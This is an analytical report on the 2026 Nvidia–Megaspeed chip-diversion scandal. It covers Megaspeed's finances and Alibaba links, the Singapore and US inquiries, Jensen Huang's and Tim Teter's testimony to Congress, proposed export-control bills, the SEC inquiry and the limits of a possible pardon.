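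AsiaOne reported that Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. It lost $20 million in 2024. According to its accounts, it spent only $844,555 in cash on investing activities that year, so it probably did not pay for most of its equipment out of its own savings. Suppliers may have given it credit, or customers may have paid in advance.

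Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, is one possible source of Megaspeed's money. In *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, Cheong and Liang (2026) described corporate records showing that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment and other assets to an Alibaba-owned company called Apex on 18 June 2024. Apex could claim these assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. The short seller Culper Research had alleged in May that Alibaba might have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's Nvidia chips.

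The pledge supports part of Culper's story. Lenders and customers who pay in advance both take security over equipment, so Alibaba very likely had money at stake in Megaspeed's machines. The records do not show how much, or that any chip left Malaysia. If Alibaba wanted computing power, it could have financed a data centre in Malaysia and used it remotely, which would generally have been legal. The pledge fits remote use better than smuggling, because a lender would normally want its security to stay where it could find it.

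It still reflects poorly on Nvidia's checks. NPR reported that Jensen Huang told senators Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible "affiliates" through media reports. Speedmatrix made its pledge about a year before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and reporters found it in corporate records. If Nvidia never looked for such records while selling Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of chips, its review of the customer was surprisingly thin. If it found the link, Kim should ask who approved the sales afterwards.

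### How many chips, and where they went

Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases have risen. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* put them at $2 billion, and the newspaper later reported more than $4.8 billion over two years. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, $4.8 billion would have bought roughly 120,000 to 160,000 chips. This estimate is rough because prices vary by generation and some of the money would have gone on networking equipment.

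Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs wrote that many of the servers never entered the Singapore market and that the companies under investigation had exported them to Malaysia. Most of the shipments Nvidia billed to Singapore were also for customers overseas, according to Chee (2026), in *Nvidia’s CEO probe and Singapore ties*. A Singapore invoice is therefore poor evidence of a chip's final destination or of smuggling.

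Some of the chips do not seem to have been in use. Cotton wrote that officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes, and that the few employees at the offices rarely saw Megaspeed's executives. Tom's Hardware cited a Bloomberg investigation that found a gap between the capacity of Megaspeed's declared data centres and the hardware it had imported.

Such a gap can have innocent explanations. Chips often arrive before a data centre has the electricity to run them, and a company worried about shortages may buy early. But boxed chips are also easy to move, and any missing from every declared site might be at an undeclared one in Malaysia or China. The finding is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove diversion, the transfer of controlled chips to a buyer or country other than the declared one.

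Nvidia could do more than most outsiders to resolve this, because it should have serial numbers for the chips it sold. The investigators could compare them with the numbers inspectors recorded at Megaspeed's sites, later repair requests, and any connections the chips made to Nvidia's software services. A repair request from China for a chip sold to Megaspeed would be strong evidence of diversion. A lack of such requests would be much weaker evidence against it, because Cotton's letter also described a Chinese cottage industry that services illicit chips.

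The registered address of Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, is less suspicious than it looks. Small holding companies often have no office of their own. *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026) found that Swiftdata changed its address in April, long after Nvidia stopped selling to the group, so Nvidia's staff could not have noticed the new address while the sales were taking place.

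### The inquiries in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police were looking for fraud under local law. They suspected that someone had sent the servers on from Malaysia, contrary to what the companies had declared. They did not investigate Alice Huang for espionage.

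The police interviewed her on 24 June 2025 and took her passport. In February 2026 they concluded that they did not have enough evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back, and she left the same day.

The police have not closed their inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. Their decision about Alice Huang is therefore weak evidence about whether Megaspeed diverted chips. The decision also reflects a shortage of evidence from abroad. The ministry complained that Supermicro, an American server maker, had given limited cooperation, and that the US Justice Department and the FBI had provided little help despite repeated requests.

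The American inquiry is older. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) wrote in a joint statement of 16 November that Commerce had opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list, and US agents inspected Megaspeed alongside Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

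This chronology complicates Nvidia's account. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because it seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's inspectors see some of the boxes. That may well be true, but Nvidia had also received a federal request for records by then, which would make almost any company reconsider a customer. The request arrived in the same month as Jensen Huang's dinner with Alice Huang in Taipei. Kim can easily find out whether the request or the dinner came first, and whether Jensen Huang knew about the request at the dinner.

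EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that Commerce later paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request. Prosecutors often ask regulators to wait to avoid interviewing the same witnesses, so the pause does not necessarily mean that anyone lost interest.

On 23 November, hours after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, Commerce moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide on additions, according to a September 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The new entries also included Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other companies in the region. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that Commerce will, by default,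 refuse applications to supply them.

Commerce said it listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diversion (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). It did not claim to have proved any diversion. The listing changed very little for Nvidia, which had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, and it does not recover chips already delivered.

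Megaspeed said on 15 November that it conducted a "legitimate and lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Bot Mutiny reported that Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights. No charges against Megaspeed had become public by late November.

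### What Jensen Huang said about smuggling

For years, Jensen Huang assured the public that Nvidia's chips were not reaching China illegally. In Taipei in May 2025, he told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) contrasted his earlier certainty with his performance before House lawmakers on 1 December.

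Two days later he changed his position, telling senators that, to his regret, he did believe smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR reported that this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged that smugglers had got Nvidia's chips into China. PolitiFact found that several of his answers appeared to contradict his earlier statements, according to PBS News' *Fact-checking Jensen Huang's Senate testimony against his past comments* (2026).

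| Date | Jensen Huang's statement | What Nvidia or the public already knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | "No evidence of any AI chip diversion" | He had known since 2024 that the US was investigating Megaspeed; Singapore had charged three men over server purchases |
| 29 October 2026 | Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's deployments | Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to see some of its boxes |
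| 1 December 2026 | Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them | Commerce had put Megaspeed on the Entity List |
| 3 December 2026 | Smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China | US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations |

Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying. "It was not a lie," he replied. "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." This is a fair answer to a charge about Megaspeed, because nobody has publicly proved that it diverted any chips, and others could have smuggled the ones he was now talking about.

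It does not justify the May 2025 statement, which covered every customer. Huang knew about the government investigation, and such investigations usually begin with some evidence, though they are not proof. He could truthfully have said that Nvidia's own checks had not confirmed any diversion. Instead he said there was "no evidence", a stronger claim that investors and officials had good reason to take at face value.

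Huang may still have believed what he said, because Nvidia's staff may have told him that the checks had found no problems. The briefing papers for his public appearances should show whether anyone at Nvidia advised him to be so definite or warned him against it.

### What "believed" covers

In Nvidia's defence, Jensen Huang told the House of his "firm belief" that the company had not broken US law (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*). He said in the same prepared statement that Nvidia had not "sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting or would divert" them (Political Wire, 2026, *Jensen Huang Doesn’t Believe Chips Were Diverted*). He used nearly the same sentence in the Senate.

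His lawyers presumably chose the word "believed" carefully. It covers a seller who thought a customer was honest, but also one who thought there was a 40% chance that the customer was dishonest and preferred not to find out more. The Commerce Department's definition of knowledge is broader and includes awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts. Huang's statement could therefore be true even if Nvidia had broken the law.

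It also concerns only diversion. If Megaspeed's real headquarters were in China, Nvidia needed a licence for its controlled chips even if they all stayed in Malaysia. A mistake about this could be expensive, because the government can impose civil penalties even on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules. In 2023 Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, agreed to pay $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei, although it said it had believed the sales were lawful. Criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison for individuals, require wilful conduct.

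The statement also does not cover indirect sales through server makers. Commerce asked Nvidia for records of both direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, so its investigators evidently thought the indirect ones mattered. Huang told senators that Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. That is largely true, but Nvidia often knows who the final customer is, especially for a large order of a scarce product.

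Nvidia has a good reply to some of this criticism. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and could have told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for further sales, as the government did with the H20 chip in April 2025. It could also have put Megaspeed on the Entity List much sooner. If officials with access to intelligence were not sure enough to stop the sales, it seems harsh to blame Nvidia for continuing them.

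How convincing this argument is depends on what Nvidia and Commerce told each other. Nvidia knew things that Commerce may not have, such as what Nvidia's inspectors saw in Megaspeed's data centres. The most damaging documents would be internal warnings from before June 2025 that somebody overruled or ignored. Nvidia's position will be much stronger if Kim finds that compliance staff examined Megaspeed seriously and honestly concluded that it was sound, even if they were wrong.

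Warren also asked whether Nvidia had accurately described the risk of Chinese military use in its licence applications. Huang said the company had argued that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology. An applicant may argue for a doubtful opinion but may not knowingly misstate facts, so the investigators should compare the applications with anything Nvidia's own analysts wrote about the risk at the time.

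### Recent smuggling prosecutions

The sums in American smuggling cases vary widely. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 federal authorities arrested four men accused of sending Nvidia chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors alleged that the men had received about $3.9 million from China and used a front company and false paperwork. The next month the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips.

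In a far larger case from March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with Supermicro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert servers to China. They said that a South-East Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme. They did not charge Supermicro itself. An indictment is only an accusation, but this one shows that prosecutors think diversion can happen on the scale of Megaspeed's purchases. By May, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) had described smuggling to Russia as well as China.

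Prosecutors in the Manhattan case allege that the defendants set up dummy equipment to mislead inspectors. An inspector who only counted machines could have passed such a site. Nvidia says it counted every one of Megaspeed's deployments. That count is much more reliable if its inspectors also checked serial numbers and confirmed that the machines were running.

### Proposals in Congress

The main proposals for tightening the controls predate the scandal, but their supporters can now cite it as a new example. Any bill not enacted by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

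| Proposal | What it would do | Progress by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way of checking the location of exported AI chips | Introduced in both chambers in May 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce control remote access as it controls exports | Passed the House, 369 to 22 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress 30 days to review and block certain chip sales to China | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee |
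| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over buyers in China | Left out of the final annual defence bill |

Cotton sponsored the Senate version of the Chip Security Act. The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the round trip was at most 800 kilometres. If the computer is in Singapore, the chip must be within 400 kilometres of it, so the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China.

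The method can confirm that a chip is close but not that it is far away, because a crowded network also delays replies. A chip in a box will not reply at all. Even so, a customer would have to explain why thousands of its chips were not replying, and Commerce might have noticed a problem at Megaspeed without sending anyone to Malaysia.

Nvidia has objected to building controls into its hardware. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that back doors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. China's internet regulator had summoned the company a few days earlier over suspected back doors in the H20, so Nvidia could also lose customers who fear American surveillance. These objections are serious against a kill switch but weaker against a location check, which need not let anyone control the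 chip or read its data.

Nvidia also undermined its own case when Huang told senators that it had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps identify where its chips are. If the technology works, a location requirement is more practical than critics have suggested. But when Nvidia described fleet-monitoring software of this kind in December 2025, it was optional for customers, and smugglers would presumably not install it. The main disagreement now is about whether checks should be compulsory.

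The Remote Access Security Act would address the possibility that Chinese companies used Megaspeed's chips without moving them to China. The argument for it is that the controls exist to limit China's computing power, and a chip rented abroad trains an AI model just as well as one in Shanghai. The argument against it is that cloud companies would have to find out who their customers really are, and some honest customers would move to suppliers outside America's reach. Renting is also better for Washington than smuggling, because the supplier can cut off a customer who misuses the chips. The Commerce Department could keep much of that advantage by restricting only the largest users, since training the most powerful models takes thousands of chips.

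Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would treat the most sensitive chip sales rather like arms sales. Supporters distrust an administration that takes a share of the revenue from the exports it approves. Jensen Huang generally argues that tighter limits hand the Chinese market to Huawei and other local rivals, who then have more money to improve their chips. He has a point, but his company also has a great deal to gain from selling to China. Nvidia objected to the GAIN AI Act for a different reason, saying it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones.

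Neither bill would have stopped Megaspeed, because it bought its chips as a Singaporean company. A licence requirement for large sales to South-East Asia would have made Nvidia explain who owned Megaspeed, who was paying and which data centres would house the chips before it shipped billions of dollars' worth of them. Nvidia fiercely opposed the Biden administration's worldwide licence requirement in 2025, arguing that it would stifle ordinary business and drive customers to Chinese suppliers. A narrower rule could exempt small orders and well-established cloud companies, though Commerce would need more staff to check the remaining applications properly.

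## Congress, the SEC and other government inquiries

As many as eight government inquiries overlap with the investigation Nvidia's board announced on 8 November. Unlike Joon H. Kim, most of the bodies conducting them can compel documents and testimony from people outside the company, so their work may fill some gaps in his. It may also hinder his investigation. Congress has already questioned two of his most important witnesses under oath and published the transcripts.

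### Letters and subpoena threats

Congress acted before the board did. EconoTimes' *House Chairs Ask Nvidia CEO to Brief Them* (2026) reports that on 4 November three Republican House committee chairmen asked Jensen Huang to brief them in private on 18 November. Brian Mast (Foreign Affairs), John Moolenaar (Select Committee on China) and Rick Crawford (Intelligence) wanted to discuss his dealings with Alice Huang and Nvidia's defences against espionage. They gave him until 11 November to reply.

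The chairmen publicised their request on 5 November. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026) calls Alice Huang a "publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset", which makes an unproved allegation sound settled. The board opened its investigation three days after the request was publicised. It must have known by then that Congress was asking similar questions, and this may be part of the reason it acted.

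Huang resigned on the day of the deadline. On 12 November the chairmen wrote to him again, and to Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. The next day the Senate Banking Committee asked Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify in December or face subpoenas (Pringle, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*). By 17 November Huang and Teter had agreed "voluntarily" to House interviews on 1 and 2 December, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026).

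A fourth House committee sought information on 18 November. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, asked Nvidia and the Commerce Department for briefings by 2 December on export compliance and Nvidia's security controls, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*.

Democrats on the Foreign Affairs Committee had separately asked Commerce what it knew about the intelligence concerns and why it had allowed advanced chip exports, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Names Investigators as Lawmakers Question Huang's Contacts* (2026). Their questions could help Kim, who has no right to see the government's files. If the government never warned Nvidia about Alice Huang, those files should confirm it.

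### Huang's House interview

On 1 December, Huang gave a transcribed interview under oath that lasted nearly 12 hours. In this type of interview, lawmakers or their staff question a witness in private while a stenographer records everything said. The questioners included Mast, Moolenaar and the senior Democrats on their committees, Gregory Meeks and Ro Khanna.

The Republicans left the interview dissatisfied. Moolenaar said Huang's "national security credibility has taken a serious hit", and Mast accused him of "willful blindness", according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). Mast's phrase resembles the legal test for knowledge in export cases, but Mast, who wants Congress to pass tighter export controls this year, was giving his opinion of a witness rather than a legal finding.

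The chairmen released the 253-page transcript on 4 December. They counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to IANS's *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026). Together, that is about one a page. The total means little by itself, because a lawyer who keeps rephrasing a question will get the same answer each time.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists what Jensen Huang could not remember: the number of chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, the revenue from those sales, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia made on Megaspeed or on Alice Huang, and why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The committee complained that he had had 27 days to prepare, counting from the first letter, but he was out of Nvidia for 11 of those days, presumably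 without access to its records.

Few chief executives could give one customer's sales figures from memory, but it is much harder to accept that Huang did not know why Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed, the customer at the centre of the scandal. Two days later he told senators the reason was Megaspeed's resistance to inspections. He may have asked someone in the meantime. If so, Kim should find out whom, because Huang's answer to the senators would then not have been his own recollection.

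The most useful exchange for Kim concerned Huang's devices. Staff asked whether Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to his phone or laptop, and he replied, "I don't believe so." When they asked whether he had ever fallen asleep in or left a room where she could have reached them, he said yes.

This shows only an opportunity for a leak, since the devices may well have been locked. But it makes his statement that he never gave her confidential information less reassuring, because she could have taken some without his knowledge. Searching his sent messages would not reveal that. Kim's specialists would need to examine the devices for spyware and compare any surviving records of unlocking or file copying with the dates the two met.

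### Huang and Teter on the Megaspeed block

Teter testified for nine hours on 2 December, also under oath. Mast said afterwards that Teter's answers "absolutely" contradicted Huang's (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). The Republican chairmen thought Teter forthright and Huang evasive, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia Lawyer Contradicts Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia said Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's.

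The chairmen released Teter's transcript on 7 December. His testimony contradicts Huang's most clearly on when Huang learned about Nvidia's June 2025 halt in sales to Megaspeed. Teter testified that he told Huang "right away", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it," Teter said. Huang had testified the day before that he "didn't know until later, quite a bit later, in fact".

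If Teter is right, Huang was wrong under oath about an important decision. Teter's version partly helps Huang, because in it he accepted the block, which a chief executive protecting Alice Huang's company would have been expected to resist. But it also means he knew early enough to warn her.

If Huang is right, Nvidia cut off a customer worth billions of dollars without telling him, which would be odd at a company he runs so personally. Mast told CNN he believed Teter had not known about the affair, which weakens the suspicion that Teter kept the decision from Huang because of it. Teter's version therefore seems more likely, though he has an interest in showing that his department acted properly. Either man could have misremembered a conversation from 18 months earlier. Emails and calendars from June 2025 should settle the matter, and Kim can get them without anybody's permission.

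Meeks said Teter also testified that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a government relations job at Nvidia. Such a job might have interested an intelligence service because it would have brought her close to Nvidia's lobbying on export controls, but people also ask powerful friends for jobs for ordinary reasons. Kim should establish when she asked, what Jensen Huang did about it and when Teter found out. If Teter knew at the time, he had an early sign that this was more than a normal customer relationship.

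Teter's 183-page transcript also raises the question of whether Nvidia's directors discussed the evidence with him, and Kim should find out whether they did. As the directors considered bringing Huang back, they asked Teter whether he would stay at Nvidia, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). That was reasonable to ask, because losing the chief executive and the top lawyer in the same month would have been a real business risk. But Teter was by then an obvious witness about Huang, and the directors were discussing Teter's future with him no more than ten days before he testified.

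### The Senate hearing and Howard Lutnick

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, promised to find out "who knew what and when they knew it", according to Hendrix's transcript. He told Huang he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew". He also said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents and correspondence, even those the company considered tangential.

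The demand came five weeks after the spying allegation but still helps Kim. It is broader than his known mandate, and employees may take it more seriously than an instruction from Nvidia's own lawyers.

Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, suggested that Huang's mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety, Mollman and Feldman reported. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors and "perhaps" to regulators. In March, before the scandal, she and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had already asked Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks about smuggling had misled officials into granting export licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

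Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas for Nvidia's directors. If the Senate committee agreed, senators could ask the directors under oath who sits on the board's investigating committee, what the government told the board before it reinstated Huang, and who else lobbied them. Nvidia has disclosed little about these matters. The directors would probably refuse to discuss Kim's advice, but they would find it hard to argue that the names of the investigating committee's members are privileged.

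Lutnick was slower to agree. He backed out of an appearance, and Scott suggested he might subpoena him (ABC News, *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance*, 2026). On 2 December the White House said Lutnick would testify. The committee still authorised a subpoena the next day, to use if he misses the hearing on 17 December (Lotz and Pantazi, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, 2026).

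He will have a lot to explain, because his department regulated Nvidia's exports while working closely with the company. According to Evans, Teter testified that a senior Commerce official asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips. Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers and put their changes into a proposal for Washington. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but letting buyers edit the terms is unusual. Teter also didn't know of any checks by Nvidia inside China on where its H200 chips had ended up. Officials were partly responsible for that failure if they approved the sales without asking for such checks.

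### The SEC's reported inquiry

The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 November that the SEC was conducting a civil investigation of Nvidia, partly into whether its disclosures had misled investors. Three days later, Reuters reported that enforcement staff were looking at possible accounting issues. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) reports that the New York Times confirmed the inquiry through its own sources, one of whom said it was at an early stage. The inquiry may end without charges, as many SEC inquiries do.

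The SEC has not confirmed any of this. Agencies normally keep quiet about open cases, so its silence is little evidence either way. In October 2025 the Commerce Department would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating Megaspeed, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a New York Times article reposted by World Trade Scanner. The department later acknowledged that it had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

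Nobody has publicly identified the accounting issues, but reporters have pointed to a change in how Nvidia describes its sales. Last year it began classifying revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of the customer's billing address, and Singapore then disappeared from the breakdown. The New York Times reported that Nvidia made the change after the newspaper's October 2025 article on Megaspeed, according to Dina. AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) said it was unclear whether the SEC's inquiry concerned this change or the scandal at all.

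There is a good argument for the new method, since investors could learn little from Singapore invoices about where the chips were. But the timing was awkward, and it removed a number outsiders could have used to ask about Megaspeed.

The change may also have created useful evidence. To make earlier periods comparable, Nvidia's accountants would probably have had to decide where Megaspeed had its headquarters. If it was in China, Nvidia needed export licences for its controlled chips. Nvidia would have a serious problem if its finance department classified Megaspeed as Chinese while its compliance department treated it as Singaporean. Both the SEC and Kim could check this quickly.

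In 2022, Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had not told investors how much cryptocurrency mining was driving its gaming sales. That case also concerned whether investors could tell who was buying the chips. Nvidia neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to *Embattled Nvidia faces SEC probe as California attorney general mulls action* (Almazora, 2026).

News of the accounting inquiry also makes it harder to estimate what Huang is worth to Nvidia. The company's shares fell 14% on 20 November, the day Reuters published its report, erasing roughly $490 billion in market value. Some of the loss that commentators blamed on Huang's absence may have come from investors' fear of the SEC.

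### Criminal inquiries, Commerce and California

Nvidia is a witness in the Justice Department's smuggling cases rather than their focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). That status could change as prosecutors read the company's documents. The department also leads several investigations involving Alice Huang, the Wall Street Journal reported.

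The attorney general, Todd Blanche, was warmer about the company, calling it "a good corporate citizen" in late November, according to Dina. The remark was odd, given that his prosecutors were still collecting evidence. Even if they ignored it, critics can now more easily accuse them of being lenient with Nvidia.

The FBI's role is unclear. EconoTimes reported that by 10 November Trump had said the bureau was looking into a matter involving Jensen Huang, without describing its scope. Vance later said there had never been an investigation of Jensen Huang. Both statements could be true if agents are investigating Alice Huang and regard him as a witness or possible victim, but no official has publicly explained the difference.

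The Commerce Department has paused its Megaspeed inquiry at the Justice Department's request. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where Nvidia is based, said on 17 November that "red flags have been raised" about possible diversion and that his office was determining whether "the law and facts justify" action. Export controls are federal law, so he would probably need another basis for a case, such as state laws against fraud.

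| Inquiry | Main question | Powers | Status on 8 December | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Foreign Affairs Committee and Select Committee on China | What risks arose from Huang's relationship and Nvidia's sales | Subpoenas and sworn interviews | Both transcripts published; chairmen want further investigation | House Foreign Affairs Committee; Inquisitr |
| House Energy and Commerce Committee | Whether Nvidia's export compliance and security were adequate | Subpoenas and hearings | Asked for briefings by 2 December | House Committee on Energy and Commerce |
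| Senate Banking Committee | Who knew about smuggling, and why officials allowed sales | Subpoenas and public hearings | Lutnick due on 17 December | Lotz and Pantazi |
| SEC | Whether disclosures or accounting misled investors | Subpoenas, civil penalties and bans on company officers | Reportedly at an early stage; unconfirmed | Dina |
| Justice Department | Who smuggled chips to China | Grand jury subpoenas, search warrants and prosecution | Nvidia subpoenaed as a witness | EconoTimes |
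| FBI | Undisclosed | Interviews, and searches with a warrant | Mentioned by Trump; scope unknown | EconoTimes |
| Commerce Department | Whether Megaspeed diverted chips | Subpoenas, inspections, penalties and trade restrictions | Paused; Megaspeed now on the Entity List | EconoTimes; Bot Mutiny |
| California attorney general | Whether state law justifies action | State subpoenas and lawsuits | Considering action | Almazora |

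The House inquiries are the most likely to stop early because the current Congress ends on 3 January. Any House subpoenas lapse then, and the next House would have to decide whether to continue the inquiries.

### How public inquiries affect the private one

Kim cannot put anyone under oath, but the sworn testimony to Congress partly makes up for this. He can now compare the two transcripts line by line with Nvidia's emails. If Huang told Kim something different from what he told Congress, Huang would have to explain the change, and deliberately lying to Congress about something important is a crime.

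Publication of the transcripts also makes Kim's work harder. Investigators prefer witnesses who do not know what the others have said, and now every Nvidia employee can read both accounts and see where they conflict. Anyone who remembers the Megaspeed block will have to contradict either the chief executive or the top lawyer, and some will say they do not remember because that is safer. Kim should interview the people involved in that decision soon and ask each of them whether they have read the transcripts.

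Government agencies may also want Kim's findings, and Nvidia could earn credit for sharing the facts. In mid-November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "we need answers in the next 10 days" from the board and its outside counsel. He had no obvious legal power to impose that deadline, and Kim could not have done a proper investigation in that time. The board reinstated Huang within about a week and published no findings.

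Giving a privileged report to the government could allow others to obtain it too. The telephone company Qwest gave the Justice Department and the SEC more than 220,000 pages of privileged documents under confidentiality agreements. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that Qwest also had to give them to shareholders who were suing it. The federal appeals court that covers California took a similar view in a 2012 case. Nvidia can reduce this risk by sharing facts rather than legal advice.

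Congressional committees have long maintained that they need not respect attorney-client privilege, though the Supreme Court suggested in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) that witnesses keep it. Courts are more likely to find that a company has waived privilege if it volunteers documents than if a committee forces it to produce them. Nvidia's lawyers may therefore prefer a subpoena to an informal request, even if the company is willing to cooperate.

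Prosecutors may ask Kim to postpone some interviews so they can speak to the witnesses first. Justice Department policy gives companies credit for agreeing to reasonable requests like this. There is no public sign that Kim has received one, but the Commerce Department's pause shows that prosecutors are already trying to keep other investigations from interfering with theirs. A short delay does little harm, but a long one would let memories fade and give the directors a respectable excuse for not reaching a conclusion, so they should tell shareholders about any long delay.

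Kim also has to avoid acting on behalf of prosecutors. In 2019 a federal judge in Manhattan found that prosecutors had in effect outsourced an interest-rate investigation to Deutsche Bank and its lawyers. A trader, Gavin Black, had to talk to those lawyers or lose his job, and the judge treated his statements as if the government had compelled them. She let his conviction stand, but an appeals court later overturned it for a different reason. If the Justice Department told Kim whom to question and what to ask, a defendant in a smuggling case could likewise argue that the government had compelled their statements to Kim.

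An SEC inquiry could create a different conflict. On 8 November, the directors told investors that they had "no reason to believe" anyone had compromised Nvidia's secrets. If the SEC asks what they relied on for that statement, the directors, who oversee Kim, will become witnesses in its inquiry and have a personal interest in how he describes their decisions.

### What a pardon would and would not stop

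On 24 November, a week before Huang's House interview, Trump said a pardon was an option, though he did not think Huang needed one. A president can pardon someone who has not been charged, as Gerald Ford did with Richard Nixon in 1974. A broadly worded pardon could therefore protect Huang from federal prosecution for export violations, securities fraud or obstruction, whether or not he had committed any of them.

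A pardon could not cover crimes Huang had yet to commit. If Trump had pardoned him on 24 November, he could still have been prosecuted for lying to Congress the following week. A pardon granted today could cover his December testimony, including his answer about the Megaspeed block.

A pardon for Huang would not protect Nvidia unless Trump named the company too. In March 2025 he pardoned the company that operates the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, along with the exchange's founders. A pardon also would not stop a state prosecution, shareholders' lawsuits or, ordinarily, a civil case by the SEC. But Trump appoints the leaders of the SEC and the Commerce Department, so he has other ways to influence those agencies.

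Congress could still question Huang after a pardon, and might find it easier to get answers. A witness can refuse to answer if a truthful answer might help convict him, but a pardon removes the risk of federal conviction for the offences it covers. Huang could still refuse if he faced a realistic risk of state charges.

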